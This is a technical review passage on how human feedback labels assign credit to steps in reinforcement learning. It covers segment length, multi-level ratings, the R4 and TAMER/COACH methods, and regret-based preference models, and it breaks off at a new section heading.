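Du and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of visit counts. Ten segments provide ten times as many observations, but each observation covers a tenth as many visits and so contributes less evidence about the policy's total return. These two effects cancel out, but not with binary labels, because shortening a segment also moves its return to a steeper part of the curve.

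The cancellation applies only to the total. In the example with states A and B, a single sum for an episode that visits both gives only their combined reward, while a separate sum for each visit would give each state's reward. If every available policy visits both states or neither, the best policy does not depend on how the combined reward is divided between them. A learner with one sum per episode can then choose the best policy and have no further regret, even if its step rewards are wrong. Because regret does not measure whether the step rewards are correct, the theorem does not show that shorter segments are useless for credit assignment with sum labels.

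When the division matters, the learner can find it by running policies that visit the states in different combinations. E-LinUCB, the algorithm for sum labels, begins with a phase of this exploration. The phase adds a term to the regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of episodes but depends on how well the segments separate the rewards. Shorter segments could reduce the regret from this phase, but the reduction would not appear in the main term of the bound.

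### The experiments

To test the binary result, Du and colleagues built a small environment with 9 states and 5 actions. Apart from the starting state, every state is worth either 0.5 or −0.5. At each step, the best action leads to a good state with probability 0.9, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.1. Each episode had 100 steps and was divided into between 1 and 100 segments. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

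The regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, and it was by far the highest with very few segments. With so few, the labels were uninformative at first because an agent that picks its actions at random in this environment has an expected return of about −24. Such an agent would probably not receive a single "good" in 30,000 episodes with one label per episode. If the segments were five steps long, about a quarter of its labels would be "good".

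However, part of the difference probably comes from the algorithm. SegBiTS reduces its exploration noise as it gathers evidence, but it gives evidence less weight when segments are long, in case all the returns are extreme. With one segment per episode, the evidence it needs before the noise starts to shrink is proportional to exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹. Unless the experimenters chose a tiny value for another setting, 30,000 episodes would not noticeably reduce the noise, so the agent would keep acting almost at random even if the labels were informative.

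The experiment with sum labels used 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes, because E-LinUCB needs too much computation for larger problems. Regret stayed almost the same for small numbers of segments and fell slightly for large ones, as the theory predicts.

### Larger problems and unequal cuts

A table of rewards for every state and action is impractical for most real tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, such as the gripper's distance from the handle. The learner then only has to find the d weights, even if there are infinitely many states. The conclusions are the same as before. The lower bound for binary labels is of the order of exp(H r_max / 2m) × d√(mN), and for sum labels it is d√(HN), which does not depend on m.

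They also cite a 2026 result by other researchers, which shows that if the learner sees only an episode's total reward and not its states and actions, the worst-case regret grows exponentially with the episode's length, even though the label is a sum.

Liu and colleagues then let the learner decide where to cut each episode after seeing it, so it could, for example, put the moment when the gripper slips in its own segment. Equal segments still give the best regret bound. For a segment of length ℓ, the bound contains one divided by the slope at a return of ℓ r_max, and this number grows exponentially with ℓ. With 20 steps and r_max = 0.5, two ten-step segments contribute 150 each, or about 300 in total, while segments of fifteen and five steps contribute 1,810 and 14, or 1,824 in total.

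This does not prove that equal cuts are best in practice. The bound assumes that each segment has the most extreme return possible for its length. But a long stretch in which the arm does nothing may have a return near 0, so its label would be informative without further cuts. Liu and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments.

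Their experiments with equal segments and binary labels used 30 states, 6 actions, episodes of 24 steps and 20,000 episodes per run. Again, regret fell substantially as the number of segments increased. But r_max was only 0.1, so a whole episode could return at most 2.4, and the exponential factor fell only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. The lower bound does not cover this case, since it assumes r_max is at least 0.5. Flat labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement. As defined, their algorithm also adds more exploration noise when segments are longer, which might explain some of the rest.

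### The cost of more labels

These results are all given in episodes, but annotators are paid per label, and each segment needs its own label. In the example with a total return of 50, an episode with 100 segments needs five times as many labels as one with 20. The learner also needs more episodes, so the total rises from 5,700 labels to 42,600. Labelling single steps is therefore a poor use of annotators' time if the only aim is to estimate how good a policy is. It is easier to justify if the aim is to find out which steps were good, for instance in a language model's reasoning.

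Labelling time per episode might not rise in proportion to the number of labels, since shorter clips take less time to watch. But the 2017 experiments with comparisons showed that people need some time to take in even a very short clip. If each half-second clip took three seconds to label, labelling a ten-second recording split into 20 clips would take a minute.

Whether the extra labels are worthwhile depends on which returns occur. The exponential factor applies to segments whose step rewards are all close to the same extreme. In the environment that Du and colleagues use to prove the lower bound, every step earns nearly r_max whatever the agent does, so even mistakes get the label "good". If good and bad steps alternate, a segment of 100 steps can have a return near 0, where the curve is steepest. The return is also near 0 if the only reward is 1 point for opening the drawer. The slope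 at a return of 1 is 0.197, close to the maximum, so splitting the recording would make the label only slightly more sensitive. Shorter segments could still help locate the step that earned the point.

People may also adjust what they mean by "good". The model assumes a fixed border at a return of 0, but someone who has watched fifty competent attempts may start to call the weaker ones "bad". This would make labels on long segments more informative than the theory predicts, although the learner would have to allow for a moving border. A scale with more than two levels could preserve some of the differences between segments that would otherwise all be labeled "good".

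### Comparisons of long trajectories

Long segments are less of a problem for pairwise labels, because these depend on the difference between two returns and not on their size. People would label two episodes with returns of 50 and 49 both "good", but under the Bradley-Terry model 73 per cent of people would choose the better one. The argument for short segments based on the theorem on binary labels therefore does not directly apply to pairwise labels.

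Comparisons become uninformative when the two returns are far apart. Everyone prefers a return of 40 to one of −40, and would still prefer it if it were 39. For this reason, the regret bound for comparing full trajectories in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* contains a factor κ, equal to one divided by the smallest possible slope. A learner can reduce the problem by comparing trajectories of similar quality, but it cannot do this with labels on single segments.

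Even if a comparison of two long trajectories is informative about their total rewards, the learner still has to divide the result among many steps. *Repairing Reward Functions* uses comparisons of full trajectories to learn a per-step correction to a flawed, hand-written reward function. Its tasks include managing traffic, setting pandemic lockdown rules and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, with episodes of 100 to 5,760 steps. The results were noisy, and with several of the competing methods the policies got better and then worse again as comparisons accumulated. The paper suggests that comparing full trajectories caused this noise by making credit assignment harder.

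That explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments did not include shorter segments. The paper also notes that small changes in a reward function can cause large changes in the policy, which could produce the same pattern. Each result is an average over only three runs, so some noise would be expected anyway.

### What a short clip leaves out

A very short clip may not give a person enough context to label it. If a half-second clip ends with the gripper just above the handle, its value depends on whether the arm then grasps the handle or drifts past it. The theory of segment feedback does not account for this problem, because it assumes that each label depends only on the rewards inside the segment.

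*SP3O* includes it in a model of comparisons. The model assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus their own estimate of what will follow, which can be wrong by up to ν. The learner can show people a total of V steps, so longer clips mean fewer comparisons. For clips of L steps, step rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

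(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ) / V) + γ^(L−1) ν.

The first term grows with clip length, because the learner has fewer clips to average over. The second term shrinks, because the part that people have to guess lies further in the future and is discounted more. With γ = 0.9, ν = 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is lowest at about 23 steps per clip if people watch 10,000 steps in total, and at about 36 if they watch 100,000. More labelling time therefore favours longer clips.

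Experiments on a simulated running robot showed the same pattern, with the best clip length rising as the labelling budget grew. The experimenters tried clips of 5 to 40 steps with six budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. In a separate test on three simulated robots, they compared SP3O with algorithms that used full trajectories. On the longest episodes, SP3O did best on all three robots with at least one of the three clip lengths they tried, although it used no more steps of labelled behaviour than the closest competitors.

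These results are some of the best evidence for clips of intermediate length, but they came from a simulated teacher with an unrealistic advantage. To estimate what would follow a clip, the teacher used the discounted reward in the rest of the recording, which a person who saw only the clip could not know. It also cast 50 votes on every pair. SP3O trains a policy directly from the comparisons without learning a reward function, so the experiments measured how well the policies performed, not how accurately the labels were divided among steps.

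*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes another advantage of longer segments, which is that they show more unusual and complex combinations of events. The experiments used artificial labels on segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps, and measured the performance of policies trained on the learned rewards. In one test, with error-free labels based on segment regret, policies performed slightly better with longer segments, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.219). The harder credit assignment in longer segments did not noticeably hurt the policies over this range. However, the longest segments had only 20 steps, and labels based on segment regret already account for where a segment leads, so the test does not show how well people would judge the shortest segments.

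## Do more rating levels help?

A five-level scale can record differences that a good/bad button loses, because a person who would call every competent attempt "good" might still give some a 4 and others a 5.

### What an extra level adds

A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information, so a choice between two carries 1 bit and a five-level rating carries at most 2.3. A rating reaches this maximum only if the person uses all the levels equally often and makes no mistakes. If 80 per cent of clips get the lowest rating and the other four levels get 5 per cent each, a rating carries only 1.1 bits on average. Ratings are often this lopsided early in training, when the agent does almost everything badly.

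More rating levels give a more precise estimate of a clip's return. If returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a person divides this range into equal levels, a good/bad label narrows the return to a range 5 points wide, while a five-level rating narrows it to a range 2 points wide. But a single rating contains no information about which part of the clip the return came from, however many levels the scale has.

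More levels can indirectly help divide the return. In the example with states A, B and C, a person with two levels might rate both (A, C) and (B, C) "bad". With five levels, they might give the first clip a 2 and the second a 1. Extra levels thus get more information from varied clips, but the clips still have to vary.

### Learning a reward from ratings

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for learning from such ratings. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and the learner adds these up to get each clip's return R. (The method allows a discount, which the example below leaves out.) It then rescales the returns so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

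R̃ = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

Next, the learner divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per rating level, so that the number of clips in each interval matches the number the person gave that rating. If the person rated two clips "bad", the lowest level, the first boundary lies halfway between the second and third lowest returns. The clips in an interval may still differ from the ones the person gave that rating.

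The learner then computes how likely the person is to choose each level. If level i covers the interval from b_i to b_(i+1), its probability is

Q_i = exp[−k(R̃ − b_i)(R̃ − b_(i+1))] / Σ_j exp[−k(R̃ − b_j)(R̃ − b_(j+1))].

The product in the exponent is negative inside an interval and positive outside it, so the level whose interval contains R̃ gets the highest probability. A larger k represents a person who rates more consistently. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the sum of −ln Q for the levels the person chose.

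In this example, a person rates a batch of four clips, each three steps long, as "bad", "okay" or "good", with k = 30. They rate two clips "bad", one "okay" and one "good", so the boundaries are at 0.35 and 0.7.

| Clip | Step rewards | R | R̃ | Person's rating | Q for bad, okay, good | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | bad | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 0.3 | okay | 0.741, 0.259, 0.000 | 1.35 |
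| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0.4 | bad | 0.259, 0.739, 0.002 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1 | good | 0.000, 0.003, 0.997 | 0.00 |

The model ranks clips 2 and 3 in the wrong order. If training swapped their returns, the total loss would fall from 2.71 to 0.61. As with comparisons, though, the loss gives every step in a clip the same gradient.

### What the loss discards

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the chosen level and has no built-in notion of order, but the intervals for the levels lie in order on a single scale. Wu, White and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the problem in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* when they object that a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. If the person had called clip 2 "good" and clip 4 "okay", the boundaries would have stayed the same, but the loss for clip 2 would have been 9.15 instead of 1.35. Still, Wu and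 colleagues got consistently better policies on six simulated tasks by adding a second loss term, which turns each rating into a numerical target for the return.

Ratings more clearly lose information about differences between clips at the same level. The probability of "okay" is highest near the middle of its interval, while "bad" and "good" are most probable at the two ends of the scale. Training therefore pulls the predicted returns of clips with the same rating towards the same value, even if the person would rank one clip above another. As a result, the person's true reward function may not minimize the training loss.

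*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that avoids this by training the model to put clips in the right order, without intervals. At each update, R4 draws one clip from each level, ranks the clips by predicted return, and minimizes the average squared difference between rank and rating. From the batch above, it might draw clips 3, 2 and 4, which have ratings of 0, 1 and 2. Their ranks, counted from 0, are 1, 0 and 2, so the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. If the model had ranked the "bad" clip highest and the "good" clip lowest, the loss would be 2.67. If R4 draws clip 1 instead of clip 3, the order is correct and the loss is 0, however far apart the returns are.

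Ranks change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and their soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

### What R4 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions that minimize R4's loss are exactly those that give every higher-rated clip a higher return than every lower-rated one. The proof makes three assumptions:

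- The person rates without mistakes, and each level corresponds to a range of returns under their own reward function.
- The reward model is able to represent that function.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption. With n > 2 levels, each soft rank may be off by up to ε, as long as ε is below (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2), which is about 0.41 for four levels. The guarantee then covers all reward functions with a loss of at most ε².

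People make mistakes when rating clips, but a separate analysis shows that minimizing squared error fits predictions to the average rating a clip would receive, so random mistakes do little harm if better clips get higher ratings on average. In a simulated balancing task, R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of ratings shifted by one level as the method of White and colleagues did with 10 per cent shifted.

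The guarantee covers the order of the rated clips, not individual steps. If clips always visit A and B together, the ratings do not determine how the reward is divided between them. No other loss could determine this from the same ratings without further assumptions.

### Does the number of levels matter?

The results for White and colleagues' method are inconsistent. With a simulated teacher that used evenly spaced levels, policies for a two-legged walker improved as the number of levels rose, but policies for a four-legged robot got worse. One of the researchers also rated clips of a running robot on scales of two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight, but the test had only one expert rater and three runs per scale.

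Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the harm from extra levels to unequal use of the scale. Most ratings come early in training, so some levels end up with very few clips. But in their own tests on the four-legged robot, with a technical setting k at 1, the average reward was higher with six levels than with two (478 against 149), though the six-level results varied widely. On the running robot, two levels did better than six with k = 1 (481 against 413) but worse with k = 0.5 (372 against 453). Since changing k can reverse the ranking, we can learn little from these experiments about the value of an extra level.

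When Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of rating levels in a reaching task, the older method's results changed considerably, while R4's stayed about the same. This suggests that the older method's variation came largely from its loss function. Extra levels brought R4 no visible benefit on that task.

Theory does not settle the question either. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2021 work on one good/bad label per episode to scores from 0 to n − 1. The probability of each score depends on known features of the whole episode, such as which coins the agent collected. If the agent also knows how its actions change the state, its cumulative regret over N episodes grows roughly like √N. The regret bound is larger with more levels, but this isn't evidence against them, because regret is measured in levels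 and can be larger on a longer scale. The experiments used four and six levels, with no two-level scale for comparison. The algorithm learns a reward for the whole episode, so it never divides the score among steps.

### Ratings against pairwise choices

In White and colleagues' simulations, ratings with five or six levels beat pairwise choices on the walker, and ratings with two or three levels beat them on the four-legged robot. They also ran a study with 20 people, who spent 30 minutes on each kind of label. Ratings worked about as well as choices on a running robot and somewhat better on a swimming robot, and a hopping robot learned to do a backflip from either kind of label. People gave about 14 ratings per minute but 8.7 choices, since a choice requires watching two clips. They found rating less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally. The ratings in this study had only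 two levels, good and bad, so any advantage came from judging one clip at a time and not from extra levels.

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the older rating method and three methods that learn from choices. All labels came from a simulated teacher, and a rating counted the same as a choice. The table shows the average final return under the true reward, over five runs:

| Task | R4 | Older rating method | Best method using choices |
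|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 beat the choice-based methods on all six tasks, but the older rating method beat the best choice-based method only on the two quadruped tasks. Ratings therefore don't automatically outperform choices, and much depends on the loss function.

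There are also reasons for some caution about R4's lead. Its simulated teacher never made a mistake and used between 10 and 17 levels, with extra levels for poor clips early on. Some of the reported p-values look too small for five runs. On the walking task, R4 and the best choice-based method had standard deviations of 173 and 199. If these describe the spread between runs, p is about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005.

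Better policies did not always come from more accurate rewards. On three of the tasks, the experimenters measured the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the learned and true rewards. R4 scored highest on walking (0.72) and on the humanoid (0.63). On the cheetah it scored 0.60, below all three choice-based methods, although its policy ran faster than theirs. The best of those methods scored 0.88.

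In separate tests, Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on fixed sets of rated clips, which isolates the effect of the loss. With four or six simulated levels, R4 had higher average final returns than the older method on all three tasks. The difference was significant on the reaching task (p = 0.040), and R4 learned significantly faster on the other two.

Eight people then rated clips of a reaching arm, a hopping robot or both, and each person's reward models learned from 100 of that person's ratings per task. R4 again did better than the older method, with an average return of −27.7 against −44.6 for reaching and 1,410 against 724 for hopping (p < 0.006 for both). Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three did not complete this survey. Nobody made pairwise choices, so the low workload does not show that ratings are easier than choices.

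### Graded choices and ties

Pairwise choices can have levels too, such as "slightly better" or "about the same". Developers sometimes collect these grades but discard them before training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3. Annotators chose among four degrees of preference, but Meta merged the top two for training and dropped the pairs rated at the lower two.

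Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is −z ln P − (1 − z) ln(1 − P), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer wins. They assume that the average z for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 0.8, binary labels are 1 for 80 per cent of annotators and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, 60 per cent might choose 1 and 40 per cent 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. Under their assumption, graded labels never make the model more prone to fitting noise than binary ones, as measured by Rademacher complexity. The benefit shrinks if annotators choose the extreme grades even for close pairs.

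The test used two small language models, with labels simulated by a larger reward model. On new kinds of prompts, the first model's accuracy rose from 76.7 per cent with binary labels to 80.2 with three levels and 81.0 with five. The second model's accuracy rose from 82.4 per cent to 85.8 with three levels, and five levels added almost nothing. Most of the gain therefore came from the third level, which allows ties. On prompts like those in training, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

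Another experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. With 25 per cent ties, accuracy on new kinds of prompts stayed at about 77 per cent for one model and rose from 83 to 85 per cent for the other. Larger shares gave mixed results, and models trained only on ties failed, because giving every answer the same reward fits those labels perfectly. These experiments rewarded whole answers, so the gains do not show that graded labels help to locate the good or bad parts of an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also trains reward models on graded choices, using ordinal regression so that the gap between two rewards reflects the strength of the preference.

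### When people use the scale differently

One person's 3 may be another's 4. Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 levels. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem with scores from 0 to 100, where some annotators compress the scale, some stretch it and others start from a different baseline. A reward model trained on the pooled scores fits an average that may not match any individual rater.

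Pooling ratings from different people can reverse the order of clips. Suppose a harsh rater gives a 2 to a clip with a return of 6, and a lenient one gives a 3 to a clip with a return of 5. R4 would learn to rank the worse clip higher. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this by training a separate reward model for each participant. White and colleagues' intervals also adapt to a harsh rater, but only if the learner sets the intervals separately for each person, so that more "bad" ratings move that person's first boundary up. Pairwise choices largely avoid the problem, because a rater who is equally harsh on both clips still prefers the same one.

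*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that a method that uses people's scores can outperform any method that uses only their rankings, even without assumptions about how people distort the scale. Keeping only the order of each person's ratings is a common remedy for this distortion. *Two is better than one* (2026), a study of ratings on online platforms, suggests using two binary scales with different thresholds. One separates out the poor items and the other the best ones, so together they distinguish more than two levels of quality.

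## What does a person's label refer to?

Most of the methods so far assume that a label describes the return of its clip, and they credit the wrong steps if the person meant something else. Someone who presses "good" may mean something the robot arm did half a second ago, or may only mean that the arm is doing better than usual. Someone who prefers one clip to another may be judging the decisions in the clips, or may mostly remember how they ended.

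### Labels given while the agent acts

In some systems, a person watches the agent live and presses a button for "good" or "bad" whenever they like. The learner first has to work out which steps the press was about, because people need time to react. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot that picks an action every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 more actions in that time.

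W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), from 2009, handles the delay with a probability distribution f. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), research on how quickly people respond in visual search tasks inspired this idea. If the person presses at time T, a step that lasted from time a to time b gets the share

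∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = T − b to x = T − a,

which is the probability that the press was about that step.

For example, suppose a person presses "good" at 2.0 seconds, and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The press must refer to something that happened between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. If each step lasts 0.2 seconds, three steps fit into this window, and each gets one third of the credit. The step from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds gets no credit, because the person could not yet have reacted to it.

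The choice of distribution greatly affects the shares. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which uses a neural network to learn from images, tried two distributions with human trainers, a uniform one from 0.28 to 4 seconds and a gamma one with an average delay of 0.56 seconds. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the uniform distribution would spread a press over 19 steps and give each at most about 5 per cent, while the gamma distribution would give the most heavily weighted step 26 per cent.

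If the assumed delay is too short, the learner credits steps that came after the one the trainer meant. Suppose a slow trainer takes a second to react, so a press at 2.0 seconds refers to the gripper closing on the handle at 1.0. With the uniform window from the example, the learner instead credits what the arm did between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds, such as pulling. If the arm always pulls right after it closes the gripper, more presses will make the learner more certain that pulling was the good part. The right delay also varies between tasks and trainers. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds in their own robot experiments, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over a second worked well.

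TAMER uses the divided feedback to train a model that predicts the feedback for each state and action. In the version that *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes, the learner multiplies the feedback by each step's share before updating the model, and makes no update when the person does not react. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not plan ahead because TAMER assumes that people have already taken the long-term consequences into account, as *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains.

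That assumption matters as much as the delay. If a person presses "good" only when the drawer opens, the agent has no incentive to move towards the handle first. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes that TAMER learns a bad policy when people report only the immediate reward.

### Labels that depend on what the agent usually does

A teacher may praise a beginner for something they would criticize in an expert. TAMER cannot represent this because it predicts the same feedback for an action regardless of how the agent has behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on the agent's earlier behavior.

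The experimenters asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Participants responded to every step with a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

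In the first two attempts, each dog behaved as described. In the third, all the dogs took the detour. The first step of that attempt was therefore the same action in the same state for everyone, and only the dog's history differed:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback for formerly bad dogs differed significantly from feedback for each of the other groups (p < 0.01). So the same step tended to get praise or criticism depending on the dog's earlier behavior.

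MacGlashan and colleagues interpret such feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does in that state. For a policy π, it is

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here V^π(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 5. While the agent nearly always picks the first, the second action has an advantage of about 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always picks the third, the second action's advantage falls to about −3. The third action's advantage is then close to 0. This would explain why trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, although fatigue may also play a part.

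The dog experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but it only partly fits this formula. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of 0, yet participants gave it −18.3 on average. They also did not punish good dogs more for the detour, even though it was worse than those dogs' usual behaviour. Participants probably compared the dog with both its past behaviour and the instructions they had been given.

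The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It learns no reward function and instead uses the feedback to change the policy directly, so its credit assignment happens in policy training. If f is the feedback, θ the policy's parameters and α the learning rate, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s).

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Standard algorithms of this type use an estimate of the advantage where COACH uses the feedback f. Therefore, if people's feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

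To let one press affect several actions, COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, which is a running total of the recent gradients. At each step, the learner updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s) for the action taken d steps ago, then θ ← θ + α f e.

The number d accounts for the reaction delay, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older actions lose influence. In the robot experiments, each step took 33 milliseconds and d was 6. Ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 used λ = 0.95, which halves an action's weight every 0.45 seconds. A special reward of +4 used λ = 0.9999, which halves it every 3.8 minutes. The trainer could therefore use the choice of button to control how far back a label applied.

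One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simplest and tended to lose what it had learned earlier. In one demonstration, the trainer used many quick presses, which TAMER adds together, to reward the robot for staying still near a ball. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded this with a single press.

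TAMER treated the single press as a measurement of how good it was to stay. If the model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a new example with the value 1 could pull the prediction for staying below the 3 for driving. In COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action. These tests were informal and the trainer was not neutral, but they show that when a learner treats a label as an amount, praise can lower its estimate of the praised action.

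### Comparing outcomes or decisions

Reaction time matters less when people compare recorded clips, since they can watch both before they answer. But it is still unclear what they base the comparison on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contrasts the usual assumption that people compare returns with the assumption that they compare segment regret.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps each. In the first, the agent moves two steps closer, and in the second, two steps further away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts that people choose each clip half the time, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

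Segment regret captures this difference. Write V\*(s) for the highest expected return the agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) for the highest it can get after taking action a there. The regret of a segment is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps. Each term is the *optimal advantage* of the action with its sign reversed. Unlike the advantage in COACH, it compares the action with the best possible one and not with the agent's usual behaviour. If actions have no random effects, the sum simplifies to

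regret = V\*(first state) − [return + V\*(last state)].

The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model uses the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but with negative regret in place of the return. It predicts that 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 98 per cent, of people choose the first clip.

The researchers built a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid to find out which model describes people better. A van loses 1 or 2 dollars per move depending on the road surface, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Some squares have coins worth 1 dollar or roadblocks that cost 1. Online workers learned these rules and played practice rounds, and each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons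 from 50 people.

Because everyone had learned the same reward function, the researchers could compute each clip's return and regret and compare the two models' predictions with people's choices. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, while guessing gives 0.69. The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual choices well. Part of the remaining loss comes from ties, which cannot have a loss below 0.69 under either model. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position had improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001).

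The regret model also led to better rewards. When the researchers split the data into sets of roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's usually performed slightly better. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to help the return model, and without those pairs its policies performed worse than choosing actions at random.

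The study was small in that its reward function had only six weights. Regret is also harder to compute, because the learner must estimate the best behaviour under every reward function it considers. The model also assumes that people can recognize good decisions. The game tested this assumption to some extent, because it was designed to make bad behaviour easy to spot and the best route hard to find. But a person judging an unfamiliar task may not even spot the bad behaviour.

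### What unlimited labels would determine

The same paper proves that labels based on regret make the reward identifiable. Suppose people compare every pair of segments of a certain length as often as needed. If they choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, their choices rank all segments by regret. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore contain all the optimal actions and no others. Any reward function that reproduces the labels must rank the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

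This does not determine the reward at every step. Potential shaping lowers V\* and Q\* in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't change regret and can't be detected from regret-based labels. Labels based on return can reveal it, but they may not reveal reward differences that affect behaviour. The paper gives counterexamples for three situations.

The first is when people never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 or wins 11 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the win were 9 instead, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But either way, people who compare returns rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their labels are the same. If they sometimes made mistakes, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of the mistakes would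 reveal the sizes of the rewards.

This problem can arise even when outcomes aren't random. Suppose an agent can quit immediately with a penalty of 3 or take two steps to finish. Finishing is better if the penalty for each step is 1, but quitting is better if it is 2. Comparisons of single steps show only that the penalty for a step is smaller than the penalty for quitting, which is true in both cases.

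In the second situation, described earlier, attempts can differ in length, so a constant added to every step's reward matters. In the example with the goal, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would make it best to avoid the goal forever. Labels based on return would stay the same, but those based on regret would reverse because moving away would be the right decision.

The third is when each segment has only one step. The discount factor then has no effect on the return, so the labels contain no information about how much the person cares about later rewards.

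The regret model also has a drawback in the gambling example. If the win is worth 11, the model implies that people prefer a gamble that lost 10 to the safe result, because gambling was the right decision. Some people may, but others will judge by the outcome.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

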